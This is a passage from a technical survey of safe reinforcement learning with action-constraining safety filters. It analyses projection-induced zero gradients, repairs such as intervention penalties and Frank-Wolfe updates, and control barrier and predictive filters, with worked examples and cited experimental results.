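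Markgraf and colleagues suggest that such errors can be useful in environment-side training. In the running example, if a₂ is held at 0.5 and a₁ varies, the filtered reward is −a₁² up to the boundary at 0.2 and −0.04 everywhere beyond it. Its slope jumps from −0.4 to zero at the boundary. A smooth neural network tends to round off this kink, so its slope is still negative slightly outside the safe set, which pushes nearby proposals back in. In policy-side training, software computes the Jacobian from the projection problem, so critic errors cannot restore the lost direction.

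But critic errors can also point the wrong way. Suppose the critic can represent only a quadratic in a₁, and training gives it the least-squares fit to proposals spread evenly from −1 to 1. Its slope is then about 0.35 − 1.02a₁. At a proposal of 0.8 the slope is −0.47, which pushes the proposal inward even though the true slope is zero. However, the updates stop at about 0.34, which is still unsafe and still leads to 0.2, so the reward has not improved. A critic that could represent only a straight line would have a slope of +0.35 everywhere and push the proposal further out.

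### Where the updates stop

We now return to policy-side training with the original single limit, a₁ ≤ 0.2, and count only the immediate reward, r = −a₁² − (a₂ − 0.5)². At the proposal (0.8, −0.4), as before, the Jacobian reduces the reward's gradient from (−0.4, 1.8) to (0, 1.8).

The second coordinate of the proposal therefore rises while the first stays at 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, each update closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and after 20 updates the proposal is about (0.8, 0.49). Learning stops at (0.8, 0.5), where the filter executes (0.2, 0.5). This action earns −0.04, while the safe action (0, 0.5) would earn 0. The reward's gradient at the executed action is (−0.4, 0), which points at the best action, but the filter's Jacobian reduces it to zero. A policy that started from the safe proposal (0.15, −0.4) would have reached (0, 0.5).

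Now move the best action outside the safe set, to (0.6, 0.5), by changing the reward to

r = −(a₁ − 0.6)² − (a₂ − 0.5)².

The policy makes the same updates as before because the two rewards differ only in the component that the Jacobian removes. However, the final executed action is now the best any safe policy could choose.

| | Best action inside, at (0, 0.5) | Best action beyond, at (0.6, 0.5) |
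|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient at (0.2, −0.4) | (−0.4, 1.8) | (0.8, 1.8) |
| Gradient after the Jacobian | (0, 1.8) | (0, 1.8) |
| Final proposal | (0.8, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.5) |
| Final executed action | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.5) |
| Reward | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Best safe reward | 0 | −0.16 |

So the harm from projection depends on the task. If the best action tends to lie beyond the boundary, as when the shortest route passes close to an obstacle, the filter would have stopped the policy from moving in the missing direction anyway. The harm is greater when the best action is usually safe, as in balancing, because the policy then needs to move in that direction.

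A developer can check which situation applies in a given state. When updates stop on a flat face, the critic's slope along the face is zero, leaving only the component along the outward normal, which is the direction from the executed action to the proposal. In policy-side training, the critic's slope at the executed action is also available. If its component along the normal is positive, the boundary prevents further improvement and no small safe change would help. If the component is negative, a better safe action lies just inside the boundary. In the example, it is −0.4 when the best action is inside and +0.8 when it is beyond. The check can be wrong if the critic's estimate at the boundary is inaccurate.

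The stall is harmless when the best action lies beyond the boundary, except at corners. For example, if the limits are still a₁ ≤ 0.2 and a₂ ≤ 0.3 and the best action is (0.6, 0), the filter corrects the proposal (0.8, 0.6) to the corner (0.2, 0.3), which earns a reward of −0.25. Moving along the face to (0.2, 0) would earn −0.16, but the Jacobian at the corner is zero, so the policy never starts to move that way.

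Markgraf and colleagues produced both kinds of stall with learned critics. They fixed a single state, trained a critic on random actions, and then updated an action vector directly 50 times, without a policy network. In a quadrotor balancing task, where the best action was safe, neither the environment-side nor the policy-side action reached it. The environment-side action stayed outside the safe set, and its projection was not the best action either. In a navigation task, where an obstacle made the best action unsafe, the environment-side action ended directly outward from the best safe action, so the filter would have corrected it to that action. The policy-side action stalled at a corner.

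### Actions with a single number

If the action is a single number, the boundary is a point, so there is no direction along it. With the limit a ≤ 0.2, projection executes min(a, 0.2), whose derivative is 1 below the limit and 0 above it, so a proposal of 0.8 gets no gradient. If the reward is −a², the best action is 0, but the policy keeps proposing 0.8, which the filter corrects to 0.2 each time.

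Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) gave the zero-gradient problem its usual name in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. In their example, the action must not be negative, so projection acts exactly like a rectified linear unit, a common neural-network component that outputs zero for every negative input. They warn that the effect can be worst early in training, when an untrained network's proposals may be far from the safe set. If the problem affects a large share of the states, most of the data contributes nothing to the policy update.

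A zero gradient in one state isn't necessarily permanent. The same network weights produce the proposals for all states, so updates from states with safe proposals also shift the unsafe proposals. These shifts may make an unsafe proposal better or worse, since the updates don't take into account the state where the gradient is zero.

Walter and colleagues tested projection on a pendulum with a single torque as its action, using SHAC, an algorithm that computes gradients by differentiating through the simulator. Two of ten runs with projection failed to converge, which they attribute to the total loss of the gradient. One of ten runs also failed without projection, so the failures alone are weak evidence that projection impairs learning. The evidence that it slows learning is clearer, because successful runs reached the same return either way but needed about 23,400 steps on average with projection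 and 12,800 without.

On Walter and colleagues' quadrotor task, where the best action is mostly safe, the average return fell from −157 without a filter to −333 with projection, and several runs slowed down or stalled. On an energy-management task, where the best action is not always safe, SHAC's return improved from about −114,000 to −89,000 with projection. That matches the expected pattern, but SHAC did badly on this task with or without projection. PPO without a filter reached about −2,700 in the runs that converged. Walter and colleagues suggest that projection may have helped SHAC by weakening its noisy gradients.

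### Evidence from full training runs

Markgraf and colleagues also trained complete policies on four tasks with TD3, which uses a deterministic policy. They ran each version seven times and evaluated every run on ten random seeds. The table shows average results for projection without repairs such as an intervention penalty.

| Task | Return, environment-side | Return, policy-side | Interventions, environment-side | Interventions, policy-side |
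|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | 0.01 | 4.1 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | 194 | 200 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | 84 | 82 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −26.5 | 17 | 23 |

Environment-side training did better on the three harder tasks of the four, though results varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 or more on navigation. Several policy-side runs on these tasks never converged, and on the quadrotor the filter apparently had to intervene at every step. Markgraf and colleagues read this as support for their account, in which a flat critic fully impairs learning only when it is accurate, while the Jacobian always removes the learning signal.

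Policy-side training performed well on the pendulum, even though it should be most fragile there because the task has only one action variable. The gradient vanishes only where the proposed action is unsafe, which was rare by the end of training, with about four interventions per evaluation. On navigation, the best actions usually lie at or beyond the boundary, so a stall should do little harm, yet policy-side training did much worse. Corners are a plausible explanation, given the single-state demonstration.

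Stochastic policies don't stall completely, because some of the actions they sample fall inside the safe set, and the agent learns what those are worth. The signal can still be tiny. In the running example, the gradient for the centre's first coordinate is about −0.004, while without the filter it would be −1.6, or 400 times as strong. In real training, random variation between batches could easily hide a gradient that small.

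The results for A2C, the stochastic algorithm in the same experiments, are consistent with this explanation. On the pendulum, it averaged a return of −177 with 170 interventions, much worse than TD3 on either route, and on the quadrotor it needed an intervention at almost every step. On navigation, where the missing direction matters less, it averaged −19.5, better than TD3 on either route. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

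Li and colleagues tested an exact projection filter on three agents carrying a shared load through nine simulated scenarios, such as narrow gates and a maze. The filter reduced collisions by 98.5%, but the average success rate fell from 67.3% to 59.3%, with a drop in eight of the nine scenarios. Some of that drop may have come from preventing collisions rather than from any effect on gradients. The unfiltered agents were in collision for more than a tenth of all time steps, so they may have completed some tasks by hitting obstacles.

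## Restoring the learning signal that projection removes

Under projection, the reward does not reflect how far outside the safe set a proposed action was. Most fixes restore this information by penalizing the policy for the gap between the proposed and executed actions. Where the penalty enters training determines whether the proposed actions stop at the boundary of the safe set or move further inside it.

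### A penalty in the reward

The usual repair in environment-side training is an intervention penalty. When the filter corrects a proposal, the learner receives

r − w‖a − ã‖²

instead of r, where w is a weight that the designer chooses. Safe proposals cost nothing. In the running example with w = 1, the proposal (0.8, −0.4) costs 0.36, and the penalty adds a slope of −1.2 in the first coordinate, where the filtered reward had none. The critic learns this slope from the data, so the algorithm itself needs no change.

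The penalty has to grow with the proposed action's distance from the safe set. A fixed penalty per intervention would lower the value of all unsafe proposals equally, so an exact critic would stay flat everywhere outside the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, agents with proportional penalties often outperformed those with a constant penalty or none.

The same penalty does not restore the learning signal in policy-side training, because the critic there takes only the executed action as input and cannot learn how the penalty depends on the proposed action that caused it. Any gradient the critic does learn still passes through the correction Jacobian, which removes the gradient's outward component. The penalty therefore has to enter the policy's loss directly.

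### A loss on the current proposal

Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, added such a term for controllers of building heating and solar inverters. Training minimizes the task's cost plus

w‖a − Φ(s, a)‖²,

computed separately for each state in the training batch, hence the name per-sample loss. In the running example it equals w(a₁ − 0.2)² for an unsafe proposal, with slope 2w(a₁ − 0.2). With w = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each update removes a fifth of the gap to the boundary. The first coordinate moves from 0.8 to 0.68, then to 0.584, and after 20 updates it is at about 0.207. It never reaches 0.2, because the push shrinks along with the gap. The filter therefore keeps executing a first coordinate of 0.2, and the final reward is no better than without the loss.

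Chen and colleagues write that the extra term directs updates towards the interior of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues object that it can only push proposals as far as the boundary. In the example, the term does push inward, but the push falls to zero by the time the proposal reaches the boundary. A large step can still overshoot it. With w = 10, the first update would move the proposal from 0.8 to −0.4, and the reward would then bring it to 0. Noise or updates from other states could also move a proposal past the boundary, but the loss does not ensure this.

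A loss that is linear in the distance does move the proposal across the boundary. Bhatia, Varakantham and Kumar (2018), in *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalized the policy in proportion to how much it violated each constraint. In the example this penalty is w(a₁ − 0.2), whose slope is w at any distance. With w = 1, six updates bring the first coordinate to 0.2. There the proposal is safe, the Jacobian no longer removes any of the gradient, and the reward's slope takes the proposal on to 0. The two losses therefore behave differently at the boundary, although Markgraf and colleagues call them theoretically similar.

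The linear loss makes the proposal oscillate when the best action lies beyond the boundary, say at (0.6, 0.5). The reward pushes the proposal out, the loss pushes it back in at full strength, and with these step sizes the first coordinate ends up jumping between about 0.1 and 0.2. Smaller steps shrink the jumps. With the squared loss, the proposal settles smoothly at the boundary, which is the right place in this case. But this loss does not free a policy stuck at a corner, because the proposal moves straight towards the corner and stays outside both limits all the way.

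In a simulated building, Chen and colleagues' controller used about 8% less heating than a version that projected its actions but left the projection out of the gradient. The difference is a little more than one standard deviation across five seeds, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra loss. The squared loss should also do well on heating tasks, because the policy that uses the least heating keeps the room at the lowest permitted temperature. Chen and colleagues recommend the loss unless the designer knows that the constraints will always bind. They add that if the best action is usually safe, the system probably needs no enforcement. That may be true of a finished policy, but a policy in training still proposes unsafe actions on such tasks.

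Bhatia and colleagues assigned ambulances and rental bikes to stations. They preferred a loss to a reward penalty because the policy gets the loss gradient directly, without waiting for the critic to learn the penalty. They compared two versions of the linear loss. The first passed the gradient through an approximate projection, while the second used the critic's slope at the unsafe proposal, even though the critic had only learned from permitted actions. The first version scored 353 and the second 316 when ambulance demand surged unpredictably, but the two were about equal under ordinary demand. With bikes, the first lost 69 customers per episode and the second 81. The weights ranged from 1,000 to 100,000, so designers should expect to tune them for each task.

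### How long-run penalties reach the interior

A per-sample loss penalises only the current correction. If the penalty is part of the reward, the critic's value estimate also includes penalties for later corrections, which can lead the agent to favour actions further inside the safe set.

If the vehicle that is 0.2 away from a wall executes a₁ = 0.2, it ends up at the wall, and the next limit is a₁ ≤ 0. If the policy then proposes 0.1, the filter corrects this to 0, with a penalty of 0.01w. Had the vehicle executed 0.1 in the first step, the same second proposal would have been safe and incurred no penalty. For first actions between 0.1 and 0.2, the discounted future penalty is γw(ã₁ − 0.1)². With γ = 0.9, its slope at the boundary is 0.18w, which favours staying further from the wall even though the current action is safe.

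This slope exists only among safe actions. Beyond the boundary, the future penalty is as flat as the filtered reward, so proposals would still stall there under an exact critic. But a learned critic tends to smooth out the kink at the boundary, as it does with the kink in the reward, so its slope at the boundary already points toward the safe actions. The immediate penalty helps by bringing proposals close enough to the boundary for this smoothing to affect them.

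Markgraf and colleagues brought this effect to policy-side training with a penalty critic. It is a second network, q_pen(s, a), which takes the proposed action as input and estimates the discounted sum of all future penalties. Its training target is w‖a − ã‖² + γq_pen(s′, a′), and the policy gradient becomes

∇θ J = E[ ∇θ μ(s) · ∇ₐ Φ(s, a) · ∇q(s, ã) − ∇θ μ(s) · ∇ₐ q_pen(s, a) ].

The second term bypasses the Jacobian. In a demonstration with a single fixed state, the squared loss moved the proposal to the boundary, and the penalty critic moved it into the interior.

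### When the penalty makes a policy timid

In principle, an intervention penalty does not lower the best achievable return, because a deterministic policy that can choose any action in any state can propose the best safe actions directly and incur no penalty. The penalty only discourages unsafe proposals that the filter would have corrected to those same actions.

But policies in training are usually noisy, and noise near a boundary incurs penalties. Suppose the best action is again at (0.6, 0.5), and the policy is a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation of 0.3. Counting only the immediate reward and the squared penalty, the best mean for the first coordinate is about 0.33 with w = 1. With w = 10 it is about 0.02, which is far from the boundary where the best action lies. A policy that can adjust its spread may narrow it instead, and so explore less.

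Ordinary safety penalties have the same problem. *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) trained a simulated two-joint robot arm to reach targets past an obstacle, using no filter and four different collision penalties. With a penalty of 20 points, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. With 1,000 points, it stayed near its starting position instead of reaching for the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 points gave similar rewards, but the 200-point penalty led to half as many collisions.

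### Updating the policy twice

Pham and colleagues' remedy combined a projection layer with two policy updates per batch of data. The first update credited the proposed actions with the reward minus the constraint violation. The second credited the executed actions with the full reward. The updates were meant to discourage the unsafe proposal and then encourage the action that replaced it.

They tested this in simulation on a six-joint industrial arm, using TRPO, a stochastic policy-gradient algorithm and a forerunner of PPO.

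| Training method | Episodes to reach an average reward of 700 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Filter, update on proposed actions | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Filter, update on executed actions | not reached in 7,000 | – |
| Filter, both updates | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

None of the filtered versions caused a collision. The failure in the third row is consistent with the error described earlier, in which the learner evaluates the policy's log-probability at an action the policy did not sample. Pham and colleagues similarly attribute the failure to executed actions that were at first too far from the proposals to represent the policy.

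The second update contains the same error. It probably does less damage there because the first update shrinks the gap between proposed and executed actions. Pham and colleagues did not test the first update alone, so its penalty may account for the whole improvement. A designer who wants a correct gradient can keep the first, penalized update and drop the second.

### Moving towards a safe target

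Lin and colleagues avoid differentiating the projection altogether. Their method builds on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a procedure from 1956 for optimization under constraints. For each state in a training batch it takes four steps:

1. Project the proposal to get the executed action ã.
2. Compute the critic's slope at ã, and find the safe action c that lies furthest in that direction.
3. Set a target part of the way from ã to c: ã + α(c − ã), with α between 0 and 1.
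4. Adjust the policy's weights to reduce the squared distance between its proposal and the target.

In a convex safe set, the target is always safe. For the proposal (0.8, −0.4), the executed action is (0.2, −0.4), and the slope there is (−0.4, 1.8). The furthest safe action in that direction is the corner (−1, 1), so with α = 0.1 the target is (0.08, −0.26). This target lies inside the safe set, so the proposal crosses the boundary as it moves toward the target.

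| Updates | No repair | Squared loss | Linear loss | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The table shows the first coordinate of the proposal when the best value is 0, with a step size of 0.1 and w = 1. If the best action is beyond the boundary, the target's first coordinate is exactly 0.2, so the Frank-Wolfe proposal approaches the boundary and stops. The method also moves away from corners, because the search in step 2 can pick a point further along a face.

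Step 2 always selects a point on the edge of the safe set, even when the best action is close by, so a fixed α makes the proposal hover around the optimum. For problems with a finite number of states, Lin and colleagues shrink α as the remaining room for improvement shrinks. They prove that the policy then never gets worse and that it approaches a point where no small safe change would help. The proof does not extend to neural networks.

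Lin and colleagues also observed the missing gradient directly. On a task with five bike stations, the gradient at the executed action was never zero, but after passing back through a differentiable projection it was close to zero for most of training. The table below gives average returns over the final evaluations of five runs. All four methods build on DDPG.

| Task | Frank-Wolfe | Projection | Projection with reward penalty | Differentiable projection |
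|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing, five stations | −15,132 | −16,123 | −16,123 | −16,686 |
| Communication network | 13,771 | 1,514 | 9,010 | 1,668 |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | −4.8 | −11.2 | −8.7 | −7.3 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 6,513 | 2,747 | 3,065 | 1,399 |

On HalfCheetah, only 3% of the Frank-Wolfe policy's proposals were unsafe, compared with more than 75% for PPO, TRPO and SAC with projection.

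The margins probably overstate the method's advantage. According to Lin and colleagues, the critics in the two plain-projection columns learned from executed actions, while the policy followed the critics' gradient at the proposed actions. Mixing the two routes this way gives a wrong gradient. It also weakens the reward penalty, since a critic trained on executed actions cannot distinguish distant proposals from near ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show how Frank-Wolfe would fare against a correctly implemented penalty. Kasaura and colleagues were surprised by how well a straightforward baseline did in their broader benchmark of action-constrained algorithms for robotics.

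Later work has mostly moved away from projection. Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025), in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, draw actions until one is permitted and give the policy an incentive to stay near the permitted set. They report faster training and action selection than earlier methods. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that projection slows training considerably when the action space is large or the safe set is not convex. It belongs to a line of work that learns an invertible map into the permitted set. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) lists this approach and Frank-Wolfe as ways to keep the gradient. Walter and colleagues keep projection but replace the gradient that the software passes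 back through it.

### The repairs compared on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of penalties and losses, in the same experiments that compared the two routes without repairs. In the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, the controller balances the system at a point well inside the safe region. In the navigation task, a point-like robot takes the shortest path to a goal, with at least one of three obstacles in between. The energy task controls a battery and a heat pump, trading electricity costs against a comfortable temperature. They tried each repair with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, with seven training runs per weight. The table shows average returns for TD3 with the best weight for each repair (in brackets).

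| Task | Environment-side | + reward penalty | Policy-side | + per-sample loss | + penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 (0.1) | −10.5 | −8.1 (0.1) | −7.5 (2) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 (2) | −66.3 | −49.3 (2) | −44.3 (2) |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 (0.5) | −51.3 | −26.1 (0.5) | −31.0 (0.5) |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 (0.1) | −26.5 | −13.6 (1) | −12.6 (2) |

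Both policy-side repairs improved average return on every task, by as much as 25 points on navigation. The comparison somewhat favours the repairs, because each repaired result is the best of four attempts. On every task, at least one repaired policy-side version matched or beat environment-side training with a penalty, according to Markgraf and colleagues' statistical tests.

The penalty critic did better than the per-sample loss on the two balancing tasks and on energy management, where safety and reward mostly agree. The per-sample loss did better on navigation, where they conflict. This fits the running example, in which the squared loss stops too early if the best action is inside the safe set, but stops in the right place and is simpler to learn if that action is on the boundary. The evidence is modest because the differences between the two repairs are smaller than the standard deviations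 of the results.

On the quadrotor, the per-sample loss raised the return by 17 points but reduced the filter's interventions only from 200 to about 193 per evaluation. This would be expected if the proposals had moved to just outside the boundary. The penalty critic lowered the count to 135, and the reward penalty on the environment side lowered it from 194 to 46.

On energy management, the reward penalty made the policy overly cautious. As the weight rose, interventions fell from 17 to zero, but every weight gave a lower return than no penalty, with the lowest at −23.1. On the pendulum, environment-side training needed almost no interventions even without a penalty, so adding one could improve little, and a weight of 2 lowered the return to −45.5. The per-sample loss was much less sensitive to its weight there, with returns between −8.1 and −8.8 at all four weights.

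On the navigation task, a reward penalty with a weight of 2 raised the number of interventions from 84 to 97 and lowered the return to −48.1. This may be because a squared penalty depends much more on the size of corrections than on their number, so a policy can incur little penalty even when the filter makes a small correction at every step.

With A2C, where the two routes coincide, the reward penalty and the penalty critic should also be equivalent. The penalty raised the pendulum return from −177 to −25 at its best weight, and the quadrotor return from −66 to −50. A per-sample loss on the centre of the policy's distribution did better than the penalty on the pendulum, at about −7, but worse on the quadrotor, at −59. On navigation, where plain A2C was strong at −19.5, every repair lowered the return. On energy management, the penalty improved the return slightly, from −14.1 to −13.4. The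 published per-sample results for that task are identical to the TD3 figures, which is probably a copying error.

Policy-side training took between 3 and 12 times as long as environment-side training, because the software has to differentiate the projection at every update. The factor was about 3.6 on navigation, where the filter only checks whether a point lies in a set, and about 12 on energy management, where it checks whether one set contains another. The repairs added almost no training time to either route. Markgraf and colleagues expect faster differentiable solvers to narrow the gap. Until then, a designer with a fast simulator could run several times as many environment-side training steps in the same computing time, and the returns in the table do not reflect this advantage.

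## Correcting with barrier functions and predictive control

Projection needs a safe action set, which we have so far taken as given. In practice, the filter must compute this set at every step from the current state and a model of how the system moves. The set therefore changes as the agent moves, and the designer has to decide how early the correction should begin.

### A safety layer learned from random actions

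Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed a layer for systems such as data-centre cooling, where operators have logs but no exact model. It watches a safety signal c(s), for example a temperature, that must stay below a limit C. A small neural network g(s) predicts how the signal responds to each coordinate of the action:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a.

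The network trains once, before reinforcement learning starts, on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. The layer then executes the nearest action whose predicted signal respects the limit. If at most one limit is active, the solution takes two lines:

λ = max(0, (c(s) + g(s) · a − C) / (g(s) · g(s)))

ã = a − λ g(s).

The numerator is the predicted overshoot, and the correction moves the action against g just far enough to cancel that overshoot. With several signals, the layer computes λ for each and applies only the largest correction. Suppose a vehicle is 0.05 from a wall and the agent proposes a speed of 1, with a time step of 0.1. The signal is the vehicle's position, so g is 0.1 and the overshoot is 0.05. This gives λ = 5 and an executed speed of 0.5, which takes the vehicle exactly to the wall.

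A vehicle with inertia could not stop right at the real limits, so Dalal and colleagues set the layer's limits slightly inside them. In ten runs on each of four simulated tasks, DDPG with the layer never violated a constraint, and it learned faster than DDPG alone or DDPG with a penalty near the walls. On two spaceship tasks, it was the only version that learned at all. Those two tasks favoured the layer because every violation ended the episode and the only reward came at the target.

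Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, got worse results on six other tasks. Policies with the layer still violated constraints on 2.6% to 18.8% of steps. TD3 without a layer did so more often on every task, though on one the difference was small (5.4% against 5.2%). The researchers blame errors in the linear model and the layer's inability to look beyond the next step. Their safety signal was also binary, 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so it gave no warning that a violation was approaching. The results are therefore weak evidence against the method where a smooth signal is available.

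### The barrier program and its gain

A control barrier function b builds the early start into the constraint itself. If the state changes at the rate F(s) + B(s)a, the standard filter solves

minimize ½‖ã − a‖², subject to ∇b · (F(s) + B(s)ã) + αb(s) ≥ 0.

The first term of the constraint is the rate at which b changes. The gain α, here a single positive number, sets how fast b may fall relative to its current value. With a squared distance and a linear constraint, this is a quadratic program. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give its closed form. Let p = B(s)ᵀ∇b, which measures how strongly each action coordinate raises b, and let m be the left side of the constraint at the proposed action. If m is zero or more, the proposal passes. Otherwise the filter executes

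ã = a − m p / (p · p).

This is the same correction as in Dalal and colleagues' layer, written in different notation. Setting b = C − c(s) turns their constraint into b(s′) ≥ 0. This is the most permissive barrier condition in discrete time, so their layer needs a separate margin.

The vehicle now starts 0.5 from the wall and again proposes speed 1, with a time step of 0.1. Its barrier is the distance to the wall, so the constraint caps its speed at α times that distance. With a gain of α = 2, the cap starts at 1, which just allows the first proposal. After that step, the distance is 0.4 and the cap is 0.8. Moving at the cap covers a fifth of the remaining distance in each step, so the vehicle keeps approaching the wall but never reaches it. The table gives the distance before each step, with the executed speed in brackets.

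| Step | Gain 1 | Gain 2 | Gain 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.00) | 0.50 (1.00) |
| 2 | 0.45 (0.45) | 0.40 (0.80) | 0.40 (1.00) |
| 3 | 0.41 (0.41) | 0.32 (0.64) | 0.30 (1.00) |
| 4 | 0.36 (0.36) | 0.26 (0.51) | 0.20 (1.00) |
| 5 | 0.33 (0.33) | 0.20 (0.41) | 0.10 (1.00) |
| 6 | 0.30 (0.30) | 0.16 (0.33) | 0.00 (0.00) |

For a proposed speed v, the correction begins at distance v/α. The gain α multiplied by the time step must not exceed 1. With a gain of 20, a vehicle 0.05 from the wall could still go at speed 1 and would hit it.

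A low gain slows the vehicle down. If the goal is a point 0.1 from the wall, the vehicle gets there in 4 steps with a gain of 10, 8 with a gain of 2 and 16 with a gain of 1. The two lower gains still let the vehicle reach the goal but prevent the fast approach, so the best filtered return is lower whenever speed matters. The size of this effect depends on the task. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) varied the corresponding setting and found that it made little difference.

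### Aliasing on a moving boundary

Both filters project the proposal onto a set with a flat boundary, so they also cause action aliasing. When the agent is 0.4 from the wall and the gain is 2, proposals of 0.9, 1 and 5 all become 0.8. They therefore earn the same return, and the correction Jacobian is zero at each of them.

The share of proposals affected changes as the boundary moves. If proposed speeds range from −1 to 1, aliasing covers 10% of the range at a distance of 0.4 and 45% at 0.05. The share also depends on the gain. At a distance of 0.2, aliasing covers 40% of the range with a gain of 1 and none of it with a gain of 10. A low gain slows the vehicle gently, but it also removes the learning signal from more states.

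Kushwaha and Biron found that a barrier filter can stop an agent from learning. They trained SAC on cart-pole balancing and tracking tasks, treating the filter as part of the environment. Four of ten runs never learned, with returns between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's values differed by less than 0.001 across the range. In a healthy run they differed by 1.14. Markgraf and colleagues had suggested that critic errors make this aliasing less harmful when the filter is part of the environment, but here those errors evidently did not help enough. An intervention penalty like the one in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) restored learning in all four failed runs at a weight of 0.3. At a weight of 1, one run recovered only partially.

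### Choosing the direction of the correction

The filter does not have to measure closeness as straight-line distance. With a weight matrix W, it minimizes (ã − a)ᵀW(ã − a), and the correction follows W⁻¹p instead of p:

ã = a − m W⁻¹p / (p · W⁻¹p).

In the earlier example with two wheels and the limit a₁ ≤ 0.2, projection changed the action from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.6), slowing only one wheel, although the best safe action was (0.2, 0.2). Suppose the filter instead minimizes Δ₁² + 4(Δ₂ − Δ₁)², where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes to the two speeds. It then slows both wheels equally and executes (0.2, 0.2).

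Aliasing still occurs, but along a different line, so (0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.9) now lead to the same executed action. Losing this distinction is harmless here because the limit would have stopped the vehicle from going faster anyway.

Good weights depend on the task, so Chen, Mestres and colleagues learn them together with the gain and the controller. They want to prevent the filter from bringing the system to rest in the wrong place. For example, if a controller steers straight at a goal behind a round obstacle, the filter may cancel the whole command at the obstacle's near side and leave the vehicle stuck there permanently. Their method simulates trajectories, differentiates them through the filter's closed form, and adjusts the weights, gain and controller to bring the system to its goal.

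The test system was a point moving in a plane. Inside a disc, the initial filter created two unwanted resting points, one of which attracted nearby trajectories, and training removed both. Around a single obstacle, training left one unstable resting point, which no linear controller can avoid. With five obstacles in a box, training removed three attracting points and left only unstable ones. These tests used linear controllers with known dynamics, so it is still open whether a neural policy learning from reward would find equally good settings. A learner using the log-probability gradient would also need an extra term, because the filter now depends on the weights being trained.

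The closed form handles one constraint, so for several obstacles Chen, Mestres and colleagues merge the barriers into one:

b̃ = −(1/β) log Σ exp(−βbⱼ).

b̃ is never larger than the smallest barrier, so the merged filter stays safe, though it is somewhat cautious between obstacles. When two barriers are equal and the others are far away, b̃ is lower than either by (log 2)/β, or about 0.14 at the β they used. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) applies the same approximation to reinforcement learning.

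### Training through a barrier layer

Without such a shortcut, policy-side training has to differentiate the solution of the quadratic program. *Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) points out that "differentiable" in the name of these layers refers to this step, not to the barrier having a derivative. The layer in *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) also multiplies the gain by a trainable positive factor. Training can then adjust how cautious the filter is, and the safety proof holds for any positive value of that factor.

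This approach still requires finding a barrier function. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, derive one from a backup policy, which they first train to bring the system quickly into a small region where a simple controller can keep it. At every step, their layer simulates the backup policy from the current state and computes how a change in the current action would shift each simulated state. Each simulated state adds linear constraints, and the layer projects the agent's proposed action onto the set of actions that satisfy them all. The backup policy's own action always satisfies them, so the projection always has a solution. A longer simulation enlarges the safe set but adds constraints.

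They tested this on a simulated quadrotor flying a vertical loop, with a ceiling that cut off the top of the loop. All 10,000 test flights stayed below the ceiling. The typical position error was 0.59 m, compared with 1.34 m with a hand-designed backup policy in the same layer. A different filter with a hand-derived barrier was just as safe, but its error was 3.71 m. That filter's constraint let it correct only the thrust, not the rotation.

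Tracking was 41% to 45% worse when the layer was added only after training than when the policy was trained with it. But when Yun and colleagues removed the layer from the policy trained with it, no flight was safe. This fits the earlier analysis of projection, because the loop crosses the ceiling and the best actions often lie beyond the boundary. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports that a policy trained with only a barrier filter also did markedly worse after the filter was removed.

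### Planning a way out

A predictive safety filter searches for a safe future directly. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed one for reinforcement learning, with a model learned from data and allowances for its uncertainty. In its basic form, such a filter works as follows:

1. The solver looks for a short sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal.
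2. Every predicted state must be permitted, and the last must lie in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe.
3. The filter executes the first action, then plans again from the next state.
4. If the solver finds no new plan, the filter can continue with the rest of the previous one.

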